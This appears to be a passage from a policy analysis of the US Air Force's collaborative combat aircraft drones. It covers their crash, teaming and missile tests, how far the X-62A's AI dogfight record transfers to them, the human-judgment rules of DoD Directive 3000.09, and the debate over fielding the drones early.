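A YFQ-42 crashed in April 2026. In Aviation Week's *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap*, David Alexander, the manufacturer's president, blames a glitch in a newly designed, high-performance autopilot that the company had developed for the prototype. Manufacturers have an interest in attributing a crash to a narrow cause that they can fix.

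If Alexander is right, the crash is weak evidence about learned agents, but it still matters for the transfer from simulation to real flight. Unlike the X-62A's safety trips, the conventional software beneath an agent on a new drone is unproven, and even an excellent agent can't fly an aircraft whose autopilot has failed.

A safety pilot might have saved the aircraft if the controls still worked and there was enough height to recover, but the crew might also have died. The crash is therefore a reasonable argument for running such tests without people aboard, and a good reason to keep crewed aircraft well away from the drones until the autopilot has a longer record.

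### Beside crewed fighters

By September 2026 the YFQ-44A and the FQ-42A had both flown with crewed fighters. Newdick (2026), in *Anduril’s YFQ-44A Fury CCA Has Flown Alongside F-35s*, and Trevithick (2026), in *General Atomics FQ-42A Vengeance CCA Now Flying Together With USAF Fighters*, both write that true teaming demonstrations are still to come. Flying alongside a fighter can show that a drone holds its position, but a teaming demonstration requires the pilot to assign it tasks and depend on the results.

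On the October flight with an F-22, Stassis reports, the pilot acted as an airborne "quarterback", giving an FQ-44 high-level directives and leaving the details to the drone. Hivemind's formation flight later that month also included tactics for air combat beyond visual range, according to Stassis (2026) in *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers*. Comoglio makes clear that the account of the formation flight comes from Shield AI, which developed Hivemind.

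At the start of December, two YFQ-42s and two YFQ-44s flew roughly 1,785 miles from Nevada to Florida for Emerald Flag, their first large exercise. Trevithick and Altman (2026), in *USAF ‘Fighter Drones’ Fly Cross-Country To Their First Large Scale Exercise*, note that US aviation authorities restrict where even military drones may fly. They expect the Air Force needed special clearances and sent crewed chase planes. Such precautions protect other traffic during a transfer flight, but the Air Force can't keep other aircraft away from a drone whose job is to accompany a fighter.

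The exercise is to include an attack by crewed fighters and drones together. Lt. Col. Lyndon Bartlett, director of operations at the Air Force's Experimental Operations Unit, which prepares the drones for service, expected it to be small. He said small steps like this provide "intangibles like trust in the CCA", and that these lessons would be as valuable as learning whether the radio or the "target" button works.

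Some problems with teaming drones and crewed aircraft are still unsolved. Trevithick and Altman link to an Air Force general's warning that pilots controlling such drones risk being overwhelmed by data. They also link to a report in which Marines say that keeping drones from hitting the crewed aircraft they fly with is still a challenge.

### Missile tests

In February 2026 the YFQ-44A began carrying inert AIM-120 air-to-air missiles (Air & Space Forces Magazine, *CCAs Start Carrying Inert Missiles, Live Fire Shots Expected Later This Year*). The test team first checked how the aircraft handled with a missile attached, then whether it carried out an operator's commands correctly in a simulated environment. In July the YFQ-44A fired a live missile over the Mojave Desert. The YFQ-42A fired one over the China Lake range in November, becoming the first CCA to fire a weapon from an internal bay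 (D'Urso, 2026, *YFQ-42 Vengeance Becomes First CCA to Fire AMRAAM from Internal Weapons Bay*).

According to Anduril's description of the July shot, Lattice received a target track (data on a target's position and movement), an operator told the drone to engage, and it fired "as instructed" (Trevithick, 2026, *YFQ-44A Fury ‘Fighter Drone’ Has Fired Its First AIM-120 AMRAAM Missile*). The test showed that the missile left the aircraft properly and that the chain from operator to weapon worked. The target existed only as data, so the drone didn't have to find anything or tell an enemy from a friend. Turkey and Australia had each fired at a real target drone from similar aircraft in December 2025.

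The Air Force awarded the production contracts in June, about two months after the crash. This was a month before the first live shot, according to Air Force Times' *Air Force completes first-ever CCA live-fire test with Anduril YFQ-44A* (2026). The Air Force therefore committed to buying the drones before either had fired a missile or, as far as public reports show, worked with a crewed fighter.

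### Whether the dogfights support these aircraft

The 2023 dogfights support one general claim that the CCA programme depends on, that learned agents can fly a full-size jet hard near another aircraft and stay within the training rules. Without those flights, plans for learned agents on uncrewed fighters would rest almost entirely on simulation and small drones.

A collaborative combat aircraft (CCA) is supposed to carry missiles and extend a fighter's sensor coverage, and its recent tests concern combat beyond visual range. Skill in a turning fight is poor evidence of skill in that kind of combat. The X-62A's long-range fights of December 2022 and its infrared intercepts of 2026 are closer to what a CCA would do, but neither has a published success rate against a real opponent.

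A CCA also has a different airframe from the F-16, with its own autopilot, engine and response to commands. The *BVR Sim* experiment is a reason not to move an F-16 agent to a CCA unchanged, so developers would have to adapt the agent and retest it.

One way to express how much of the X-62A's record carries over is to count each of its flights as a fraction w of a CCA flight. After n flights without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate becomes

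$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/(wn)}.$$

ACE's 21 flights give a bound of 13% if w is 1, 25% if w is one half and 76% if w is one tenth. Evaluators can't easily measure w without flying the drones many times, and those flights would leave little need for the X-62A's flights as evidence.

Some people and organisations worked on both programmes. Shield AI had an agent on the X-62A and now has software on the YFQ-44A. The 412th Test Wing, the parent of the Test Pilot School, took part in the July missile test. Engineers have probably also applied lessons from one programme to the other, such as Shield AI's finding that its agent should control its closing speed according to distance.

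That is much less than reusing a tested agent or a safety case, the written argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* cites the drone's own earlier tests in support of the missile shot and doesn't mention the X-62A. Officials have often said that the F-16 work informs the drones, which could mean anything from installing the same monitor to engineers discussing the work. To rely on the X-62A's record, an evaluator would need documentation of which agent, monitor or simulator was reused, what had changed in it and which conditions the earlier tests covered.

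### What the rules require before fielding

The January 2023 version of Defense Department Directive 3000.09 doesn't ban autonomous weapons, but it requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also requires realistic testing against adversaries who adapt and take countermeasures.

Under the directive, a weapon is autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Senior officials must generally approve such a weapon before formal development and again before fielding, though the department can waive the review for urgent military need. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. It is exempt from the senior review, but one on an uncrewed aircraft must not select new targets by itself after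 losing its link.

The Air Force says that a CCA "will not autonomously employ weapons" and that only a human operator may decide to release one. In the same press release, Gen. Dale White, who oversees critical weapons programmes, says the drones can carry out the firing sequence "autonomously within pilot-defined parameters". How much the human decides therefore depends on those parameters, as three invented instructions show.

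| Pilot's instruction | Who selects the target | Likely category |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fire at this track once it is in range | The pilot | Semi-autonomous |
| Fire at these four tracks in whatever order works best | The pilot selects the group, the drone the order | Semi-autonomous |
| Fire at any enemy fighter in this area for ten minutes | The drone | Autonomous |

The July shot followed the first kind of instruction. The third kind would probably need the senior review, even though a pilot had set its limits. Even with the first kind, the pilot making the decision may have no way to check that a track from someone else's sensor is an enemy aircraft.

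The directive also requires a weapon to be tested again if it changes after its initial operational test, including through machine learning. Developers changed the X-62A's agents almost daily. To do the same with a fielded weapon, they would have to repeat the tests just as often.

More detailed guidance came from the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, which Congress created in 1983 to judge new weapons independently of the armed services. In December 2024 the department issued the office's Manual 5000.101, on operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems, and Manual 5000.102, on validating the simulations that such tests use as evidence. Officials accredit a simulation for a particular purpose, so a good F-16 model would need new checks before it could support claims about a YFQ-42A.

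In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's operational test office to shrink from 94 people to 46. He argued that it duplicated work done elsewhere and that the change would save more than $300 million a year. His argument has some merit, since the services already run extensive tests. But an outside opinion is particularly useful when a service has ordered a weapon before most of its testing, because its own officials then have a decision to defend. With half the staff, the office has less time to examine how a learned agent behaves in unusual situations, which take a long time to test.

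### Fielding early

The strongest argument for giving operators these drones early is that pilots can't learn an agent's habits from a report. In the first half of 2026, the Experimental Operations Unit flew the YFQ-44A from Edwards, which the U.S. Air Force's *Experimental Operations Unit accelerates Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* describes as earlier, operator-driven experimentation. The Jerusalem Post reported that ordinary airmen, rather than engineers or test pilots, loaded mission plans, started the automatic taxi and take-off, and gave the drone tasks in flight. The unit's commander, Lt. Col. Matthew Jensen, said they were "learning by doing", at a level of risk that the Air Force's most senior leaders had accepted.

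Auto-GCAS offers some support for this view. F-16 pilots trusted it more as they gained experience and came to understand its faults. Early users of the drones may similarly discover problems that developers would never think to test. They are also less likely than the developers to be fond of the software. Supporters add that delay is also dangerous. TWZ's *YFQ-44 Fury Fighter Drone Wraps Contested Operations Test* quotes Brig. Gen. Douglas Wickert, who commanded the 412th Test Wing, recalling Frank Kendall's warning that "we are out of time". If war with China came before the drones were ready, pilots would have to fight without their extra missiles and might take risks that a drone could have taken.

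Col. Timothy Helfrich, who is responsible for buying fighters, said in Inside Unmanned Systems' *Anduril’s YFQ-44A Completes First Experimental Testing with Air Force Operators* that an "85% solution" today is infinitely better than a complete one that never arrives. The 85% is a figure of speech, but whether he is right depends on what is missing. Pilots can plan around known gaps, such as an inability to refuel in flight. But if the agent behaves badly in 15% of situations and nobody knows which, a pilot who meets ten independent situations has about an 80% chance of encountering at least one bad one.

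The case against early fielding is that crews would fly beside an agent whose limits nobody has measured. When pilots learned to trust Auto-GCAS, the evidence for it already existed. They might come to trust a new agent just as much after a few successful exercises. Helfrich also said that close work with operators lets the Air Force trade operational risk against acquisition risk. Acquisition risk is mostly the danger of buying late or wasting money, while operational risk falls on the crews, who don't decide how much of it to accept.

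Pilots could be completely satisfied, as Mark Kelly demands, and still be wrong to trust the drones. Using the drones calibrates pilots' trust only when they see failures as well as successes and find out what caused them. If the drones perform well in an exercise with good weather and a reliable data link, pilots will become more confident without learning what happens when the link fails.

Early fielding therefore seems justified for jobs where a failure would mean losing only a drone, such as scouting well ahead of the fighters. It is much harder to justify in close formation, where a remote operator has only a few seconds to correct a mistake, or when the drone chooses its own targets. The Experimental Operations Unit could make exercises like Emerald Flag far more informative by writing down its predictions of what each drone will do, cutting the data link in some runs, and telling the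 pilots afterwards which predictions were wrong.
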